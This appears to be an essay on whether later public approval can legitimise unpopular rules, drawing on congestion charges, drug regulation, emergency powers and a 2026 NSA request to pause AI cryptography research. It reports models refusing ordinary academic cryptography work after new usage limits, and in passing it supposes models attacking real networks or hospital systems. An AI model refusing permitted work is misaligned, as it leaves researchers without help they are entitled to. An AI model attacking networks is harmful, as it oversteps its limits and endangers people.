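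| Prohibition | Disputed | Heavy for drinkers | No | Yes, through the conventions |
| Fluoridation | Hardly any | None | No | In some towns |

Stockholm had all four advantages, so we cannot tell from it which of them mattered. Comparing the seat-belt laws with the interlock is more useful, because both aimed to get the same people to wear the same belts. The interlock enforced the rule on every journey, whereas a driver who ignored a belt law usually got away with it. That suggests the burden mattered a lot, although Americans had also had another decade to get used to belts by the time the laws passed.

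A light burden isn't always enough to win public acceptance. Water fluoridation requires no effort from residents, yet voters sometimes reject it. People don't notice the cavities it prevents, and residents who object to fluoride can't easily avoid it. An AI rule that prevents rare disasters could face similar opposition even if it placed no burden on users.

### What later approval can prove

People may come to approve of a rule because it turned out better than they feared, or just because they got used to it. The best evidence on this comes from Gothenburg, Sweden, which introduced a congestion charge in January 2013. Support rose afterwards, as in Stockholm. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2014), which used surveys of residents from before and after the change, attributes the rise mainly to status quo bias, a preference for whatever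 arrangement is already in place. It attributes none of the rise to benefits being larger than people had expected.

This weakens the argument from later approval, but it also weakens the argument from earlier opposition. If people prefer whatever exists, some of those who opposed the charge in 2012 did so only because the roads were free at the time. Neither the earlier opposition nor the later approval is then a good guide to whether the charge was worth having. Stockholm's referendum was a better test than a poll because residents had recently experienced both arrangements. The city switched the charge off at the end of July and voted seven weeks later, when the traffic had mostly come back.

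People also remember changes in their own opinions poorly. In Stockholm, 29% of voters said during 2006 that they had become more positive about the charge that year. When Eliasson's surveys asked in 2007 about the same period, only 13% said so. If a regulator asks people years later whether they ever minded a rule, many who did will have forgotten.

People sometimes come to approve of a rule because it has taken away the alternatives. The philosopher Jon Elster examined this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If a government banned AI companions for ten years, lonely people might stop wanting them, partly because the companies that made them had closed and nobody they knew had used one. Their contentment would be real, but it would not show that they were better off than they would have been with AI companions.

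Even a lack of complaints can mislead. After Italy blocked ChatGPT, programmers' output recovered within days, probably because they found ways to bypass the block. An official who looked only at output might have thought the programmers were managing well without ChatGPT.

The best-known examples are also a biased sample, because legislatures repeal many of the rules that stay unpopular. A minister who cites seat belts but not the interlock therefore overstates how often the public comes to accept unpopular rules. Suppose governments impose twenty such rules. The public comes to accept eight, and legislators repeal ten of the other twelve. Anyone who looks only at the ten remaining rules may conclude that the public accepts 80% of unpopular rules in time, when the true figure is 40%.

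A deeper objection is that someone can welcome a result and still have been wronged by the way it came about. Suppose a surgeon removes a patient's tonsils and, without asking, also straightens his nose. The patient may be delighted with his nose, but the surgeon had no right to operate on it. His delight is a reason for him to forgive her, and perhaps for a court to award him little in damages, but it doesn't give her permission to do the same to the next patient.

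The philosopher Gerald Dworkin used the phrase "future-oriented consent" in *Paternalism* (1972) for the approval that parents expect from their children later. He thought of a parent's restrictions as a bet that the child will eventually see that they were wise. The bet is reasonable for a child of four, who cannot yet judge for herself. A government that makes the same bet about adults treats them as if they could not judge either, which is what critics of guardianship object to.

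Later approval also cannot authorise a rule when an agency issues it, because at that point the agency has only a forecast that people will approve. Such forecasts are unreliable even when people are predicting their own choices. *Repeal of the Massachusetts seat belt law* (Hingson, Levenson and colleagues, 1988) reports a survey of adults in the state in the summer of 1986, while the law was in force. In the survey, 61% said they would vote to keep the law, but only 47% of voters did so that November. Supporters and opponents were equally likely to vote, and 15% of those who had supported the law in the summer had changed sides.

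The people who later approve of a rule may not include those it harmed. Patients who die while a safety test delays a medicine cannot say afterwards that the delay was worthwhile. Whether something is wrong also does not depend on what the majority later thinks, since the British slave trade would have been just as wrong if the public had never turned against it.

Later approval is therefore some evidence that a measure was justified, especially if people can compare life with and without it. But it does not by itself show that the body had the right to impose the measure.

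### A promised vote after a trial

A defender of Stockholm's approach can accept all this and reply that the city relied only briefly on a forecast of consent. It tried the charge for seven months and then held a vote, in which voters consented to it. Brandon Fuller of New York University's Marron Institute calls this "try before you buy" (Fuller). Edinburgh instead asked its voters about a congestion charge before they had experienced one, and a clear majority rejected it.

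This is the best version of the argument from later acceptance, because objectors know when the rule will end unless they agree to keep it. Eliasson reports that the most common complaint about Stockholm's charge was that it lacked democratic legitimacy, because the mayor had broken her promise. The referendum and the later agreement between the parties largely resolved that complaint.

The vote justified the charge only for the period after it. Residents who voted in September 2006 could agree to go on paying, but they could not authorise what the city had already charged them over the seven months from January. An act of parliament authorised those earlier charges, and it was valid authority even though the politicians behind it had broken their word. If an agency without such authority imposed a trial, promising a later vote would make the trial less objectionable but not legitimate.

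Gothenburg shows how the promise can fail. Opponents of the charge collected enough signatures to get a referendum in September 2014, and 57% voted to abolish it, but the vote was only advisory, like Stockholm's. Transport & Environment's *Rail tunnel financing saves congestion charge in Gothenburg* reports that the council kept the charge because it had no other way to pay for a rail tunnel. The vote could not change much because the city had already committed the money. Börjesson and Kristoffersson (2017), in *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, found that support fell again after the city raised the charge in 2015.

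Hysing (2015), in *Citizen participation or representative government*, notes that broad support on the elected council gave the tax its legitimacy, while politicians neglected or resisted direct citizen involvement. He warns that this might damage trust in democratic institutions even if people came to accept the tax. *How Policy Legitimacy Affects Policy Support Throughout the Policy Cycle* followed Gothenburg residents through three phases of the tax and found that their support in one phase depended partly on how legitimate they had considered earlier phases. A rule that people see as illegitimate early on can therefore have less support later, though this finding concerns only perceived legitimacy.

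Whoever chooses the date of a vote also has power over its outcome. *Long-term effects of the Swedish congestion charges* (Börjesson, 2017) recommends a trial and advises cities to avoid a referendum just before a charge begins. This is sensible if the aim is to let people judge from experience. But support in Stockholm was 34% just before the trial and 53% during it, so officials who can choose the date can nearly determine the outcome. They should fix the date before the trial starts, and someone other than the rule's sponsors should measure the trial's results.

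Someone also has to decide who gets to vote. Stockholm's parties had promised to follow the vote in the city, although many people who paid the congestion charge lived outside it. Several suburbs held their own votes, and a majority of all the votes combined opposed the charge. But that total is biased against the charge, because the only suburbs that voted had centre-right majorities and polls showing opposition. A state's trial of an AI rule can raise the same problem if companies change their products for the whole country.

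### AI rules that governments could try out

A trial works best if its effects appear within months, the people it burdens can vote, and the government can restore the old arrangement. Some AI rules meet these conditions fairly well. A state could forbid AI companions for children during one school year and compare sleep, loneliness and schoolwork with those in a similar state. A county could require a person to review every refusal of a benefit, and the county could then publish how many refusals the reviewers reversed and how much longer applicants waited. Residents would then vote on whether to keep the rule.

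The United States has no national referendums, so a federal trial would need a substitute. Congress could set a law to expire after the next election unless the newly elected members renewed it. This is weaker than a direct vote because AI rarely decides elections, but supporters of the rule would have to act to keep it. A trial of this kind could at least show the burdens of a licensing scheme. After two years, legislators would know how long the tests took, how many serious faults the tests found, and whether small developers had given up.

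Voters would not know whether the scheme had prevented a catastrophe. Suppose it cuts the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of two years without a catastrophe is about 98% without the scheme and 99% with it, so voters would learn almost nothing from two such years. They would notice the delays but not the benefit, and might repeal a good rule for the same reason that towns stop adding fluoride to their water. Reports of near misses, such as a tester stopping a model that had started to attack a real network, could help, but voters would still have to trust whoever judged how close each one came to catastrophe.

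Permissions can be harder to reverse than restrictions. A town can lift a two-year ban on data centres, but if it allows one as a trial, the building will still be there afterwards. A government that lets a company publish the files that make up a powerful model cannot undo the release, because people around the world will have copied them. "Try it and see" is therefore a better argument for temporarily limiting such releases than for allowing them, although a limit can do lasting damage if it bankrupts a developer or lets a less careful one get ahead.

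Governments should not rely on later approval at all to justify rules that affect people's ability to disapprove. If officials controlled what chatbots may say about the government, people would form their opinions of that rule partly through those chatbots. Bostrom's "freedom tags", surveillance cameras that everyone would wear, would be worse, since anyone who campaigned to abolish them would be recorded doing so. A large majority for keeping either rule might mean that people were content, or that they no longer heard objections or were afraid to make them.

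## How the cost of error and the lack of time change the answer

Trials and referendums take months, and an official who must decide this week whether a company may release a new model cannot wait for either. She could mistakenly let an unsafe model out or block a safe one. How sure she needs to be that the model is dangerous before she blocks it depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### A worked example

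All the numbers in this example are invented. Releasing an unsafe model costs 100, blocking a safe one costs 10, and the two correct decisions cost nothing. If $p$ is the chance that the model is unsafe, releasing it has an expected cost of $100p$ and blocking it has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$. Blocking is better when

$$100p > 10(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{10}{110} \approx 9\%.$$

Experts who put the danger at 15% would block the model, and a public that puts it at 5% would not. So far they disagree only about a fact, which seems to favour whoever estimates $p$ better.

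But the public may also care more about what it would lose. If many people are waiting for the model's help with an illness, they might value the lost benefit at 20 instead of 10. The threshold then rises to 20/120, or about 17%, so the experts' estimate of 15% no longer supports blocking the model, even if that estimate is exactly right. The threshold depends partly on how much people want what the model offers, which testing does not reveal.

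The size of the harm matters in the same way. If the harm from an unsafe release would be 100,000 and the lost benefit is still 10, the threshold falls to about 0.01%. The experts and the public would then both block the model, and their disagreement about $p$ would not matter. However, the decision would rest almost entirely on the figure of 100,000, which is probably the hardest one to check. Bostrom's vulnerable world argument has this weakness, since anyone allowed to choose the size of the catastrophe can justify almost any restriction.

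People also tend to count the losses that fall on them. A company that would lose 10 from a block, but would bear only 20 of the 100 in harm, does best to release the model unless $p$ exceeds 10/30, or 33%. An official who would be blamed for all 100 in harm, but for only 1 of the 10 lost to a block, does best to block the model if $p$ is above about 1%. The two could agree that $p$ is 5% and still make opposite decisions.

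### Holding a model back for a test

The official might instead hold the model back for a short time, at a cost of 2, while testers examine it. If the test is perfect, she will release a safe model and block an unsafe one, so the total cost is 2 whatever $p$ is. The hold is better than immediate release if $p$ is above 2%, and better than a permanent block if $p$ is below 80%. With the original costs, the expected cost of each choice is:

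| Choice | Public's estimate (5%) | Experts' estimate (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5 | 15 |
| Block permanently | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| Hold, then a perfect test | 2 | 2 |
| Hold, then a test that misses 30% of unsafe models | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Both sides should therefore accept the hold even though they disagree about $p$. They need to agree only that $p$ lies between 2% and 80%. If the hold proves unnecessary, the loss is 2 rather than 10. This doesn't give an agency the right to impose a hold, but the agency can justify one without first winning the argument about how dangerous the model is.

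A worse test matters much less to people who doubt the danger than to people who are very worried. If the test misses 30% of unsafe models, the hold has an expected loss of $2 + 30p$ and is better than release when $p$ is above about 2.9%. But it is better than a permanent block only when $p$ is below 20%, so someone who puts the danger at 25% should prefer the block. Many people who want to stop frontier AI altogether think the danger is high and the tests are poor, so a pause for testing may not be much of a compromise for them.

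The agreement also depends on the hold being short. If each month of delay counts as a loss of 2, a perfect test that takes three months means a loss of 6, and the public would rather release the model at once. The experts would still accept the test, and would accept one that took up to about four months.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Drug regulators have faced this choice for decades. In September 1960 the US Food and Drug Administration gave Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer, an application from the William S. Merrell Company to sell thalidomide. The drug was a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain, where some doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Under a 1938 law, Merrell could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

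Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was too thin and sent the application back. Each resubmission by Merrell started another 60-day review. The company contacted the agency about fifty times and complained to her superiors. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who took the drug, and she later asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. That November a German doctor, Widukind Lenz, linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Fewer than twenty cases were known in the United States, where Merrell had given tablets to more than a thousand doctors for what it called trials.

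Kelsey could see that evidence was missing, which was much easier than knowing that thalidomide caused birth defects. She did not know that, or claim to. Each of her refusals delayed approval for a short time. The delay had a drawback, because the usual sedatives of the time could be fatal in overdose and thalidomide seemed not to be, but doctors had other drugs to prescribe.

She also had a clear right to refuse under the 1938 law, which Congress had passed after a liquid medicine poisoned more than a hundred people. The case is therefore a good example of an expert using democratic authority to override a firm. It does not show that an expert may override the public, since hardly anyone outside the industry had an opinion on the application.

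### The cost of slower approval

In October 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked, not only that they were safe, and ended the rule that drugs were approved automatically after 60 days. The economist Sam Peltzman studied the results in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier figures to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed most of the fall to the law. He found little sign that it had kept ineffective drugs off the market, and estimated that it harmed consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on their medicines would.

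At about the same time, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and described a "drug lag". In the early 1970s British doctors could prescribe several beta blockers, which treat heart disease, while American doctors had only one. Some American patients probably died for lack of the others. But one of the British drugs, practolol, damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later.

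Peltzman's critics doubted that the law explained so much of the decline. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had also fallen in Britain, which had not adopted the American rules, though it had fallen much more in the United States. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency had already begun to ask for evidence of effectiveness in the 1950s, so 1962 does not neatly divide a lax period from a strict one. Counting new drugs also gives a near copy of an existing sedative the same weight as the first treatment for a fatal disease.

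A later change probably provides better evidence. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on pessimistic assumptions, they estimated that drugs later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of about 56,000 years of life. But Carpenter and two colleagues reported the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems afterwards. Hiring more reviewers seems to have done a lot of good, though rushing them just before deadlines seems to have done some harm.

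Regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad approval are easier to see than the victims of a delay. Parents whose child was harmed by thalidomide know what happened, but a widow may never learn that a drug sold abroad would have saved her husband. AIDS patients were an exception because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. In October 1988, about a thousand people protested outside the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By 1992, the FDA had formal rules for approving some drugs on early evidence if the companies promised to finish their trials later.

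This made approval reversible, at least in principle. The agency approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, under these rules in 2011. A large trial found in 2019 that it did not work, but it stayed on the market until 2023. An AI regulator that grants a provisional licence should therefore decide in advance who will withdraw it and on what evidence, because a company earning money from a model will resist losing the licence.

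### Acting before consent

Kelsey could act under an existing law, but a government facing a dangerous AI model may not have one. Testers might find on a Friday night that a model already on sale can shut down hospital networks, when the legislature doesn't meet until Tuesday and has never voted on such a case. John Locke thought that political power rested on consent, but he still allowed rulers to act without a law in circumstances like these, because legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything. He left the people to judge afterwards whether the ruler had acted for their good.

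It is safer for a legislature to create the emergency power in advance, because then only the particular use of the power happens without prior consent. Under Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988, ministers may declare an emergency at once but must ask Parliament within seven sitting days to confirm it. A public order emergency ends after 30 days unless Parliament extends it, and the government must hold an inquiry afterwards.

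Canada's government first used the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022, against lorry drivers and others who had blocked the centre of Ottawa in protest at pandemic rules. Banks froze some of their accounts. The House of Commons confirmed the emergency a week later by 185 votes to 151, and the government ended it on 23 February. A public inquiry concluded that ministers had met the legal test for using the act, but a federal judge ruled in 2024 that they had not. The reviews were still useful despite this disagreement, because Canadians could read both sets of reasons and vote accordingly.

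An emergency power over AI would need similar limits:

- Narrow scope: an official could suspend the model that attacks hospitals, but not every model its developer sells.
- Expiry: the suspension would end on a fixed date unless an accountable body renewed it.
- Later review: people who did not give the order would see the evidence for it and publish what they could.

Expiry dates do little if renewal is a formality. American presidents have renewed the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than forty times. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed letting a simple majority of the legislature approve emergency powers for two months, then requiring 60%, 70% and finally 80% of the vote for each further two months. This suits a temporary hold, whose burden grows the longer it lasts. But once the threshold reached 80%, a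 little over a fifth of legislators could end a suspension that was still necessary, and an AI company might be able to win over that many without spending much.

Urgency justifies acting without authorization only until a body with the right to decide can do so. A model that is attacking hospitals tonight meets that test. The risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 generally does not, however serious it is, because legislatures have time to vote on how to respond. A legislature that has had time to consider a proposal and has not passed it is different from one that cannot meet in time, though people who think the danger is that great may be frustrated that Congress has not acted.

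### The NSA's request

Review is harder when officials will not disclose their reasons for a restriction. On 3 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that coordinates with it. A Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites unnamed sources who said that Google had also paused and that Anthropic had held off since October. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the talks back to the summer and mentions a fear among intelligence officials that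 China might steal the laboratories' work.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, but did not mention a pause. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

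There is a good case for a short pause, because nobody can take back a published method of attack and organisations need time to change their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves expect to finish moving to newer standards without the weaknesses in the first half of 2027.

Critics reply that a pause also stops the people who find weaknesses in order to fix them. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on research could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Geller (2026) reports similar objections from large companies and independent experts in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser defends stress-testing codes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She also thinks that slowing legitimate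 research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, a view the companies cite approvingly in their joint statement.

If she is right, the threshold for a restriction goes up. If a rival in the invented example has a 60% chance of causing the same harm anyway, blocking an unsafe model avoids only 40 of the expected 100. Blocking is then worthwhile only if $p$ exceeds 10/50, or 20%, so the experts' 15% would no longer be enough.

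The NSA's right to restrict the research is more doubtful than the case for a pause. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes the agency's legal authority as unclear. According to Reuters' sources, the agency is also considering longer-lasting rules under which some AI staff would need security clearances, customers would have less access to code-breaking abilities, and the NSA would see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

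A company has little to challenge in court when the government makes a request instead of issuing an order. The companies may not want to challenge a request anyway. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research happens and who sees it. Anthropic may also find a request hard to refuse, since the government had forced its best models offline only months earlier.

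The companies cannot consent for the researchers who depend on their models. Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer who opposes the restrictions, reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that models now refuse to help colleagues with ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks before. While he was writing the essay, Anthropic announced limits for all its customers on research into breaking widely used cryptography. It conceded that these might block legitimate work, including the design of new cryptography, but expected them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models. That figure is tiny partly because few people are cryptographers, and it doesn't measure how much the limits hinder those who are. It is also unclear whether the NSA had any part in the limits, so a researcher who objects does not know whether to appeal to Anthropic or the NSA.

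VandeHei calls the government's handling of the matter smart and proactive. He also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, "like a secret regulatory regime". He may be right that officials are making good decisions, but voters can't have authorised a system of regulation they didn't know existed.

### Consenting to a secret

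Voters can consent to a public rule without seeing all the evidence behind each use of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a democracy may keep some secrets if citizens and their representatives can openly debate which kinds to keep and why. For example, Congress could pass a law that lets the government pause research into breaking widely used cryptography. The law would state what evidence officials need and how many weeks a pause may last. Legislators could debate these terms without learning which code was weak.

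Somebody outside the agency would still have to check the secret evidence, and the NSA's history shows how that can go wrong. In 2006 a secret court that heard only the government's side accepted its argument that a counter-terrorism law let the NSA collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public found out in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. A federal oversight board then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In 2015 an appeal court held that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

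The court had kept its reading of the law secret along with the evidence, so for seven years the public could not object to either. A better system would publish the legal interpretation and appoint someone with a security clearance to argue against the government. For cryptography, that person would need advice from independent cryptographers who could judge whether a weakness was as serious as officials thought.

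Outside advice matters especially here because the NSA can gain from weaknesses that nobody else knows about. In two past cases, outsiders could not tell at first whether the agency's involvement was helpful. In the 1970s it helped alter a proposed American encryption standard without explaining why, and many researchers suspected sabotage. About fifteen years later they learned that the changes had protected the standard against a method of attack that was not yet public. In 2006 the NSA backed a random number generator, and outside researchers soon found that it could contain a hidden back door. The US standards agency withdrew the generator in 2014, after the Snowden leaks.

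Even the official warnings this December were hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) notes that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a joint statement by the NSA and two other bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, since a significant threat need not be immediate, but ordinary readers could not tell how worried to be.

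The law should also require officials to publish their reasons once it is safe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail because they did not affect any system in use. The December findings should become safer to publish as organisations change their encryption, although spies may have stored old messages that they could still decode. An independent body, not the NSA, should decide when the remaining danger is small enough. If the reasons then turned out to be poor, voters could not undo the pause, but they could take the power away from the people who had misused it.
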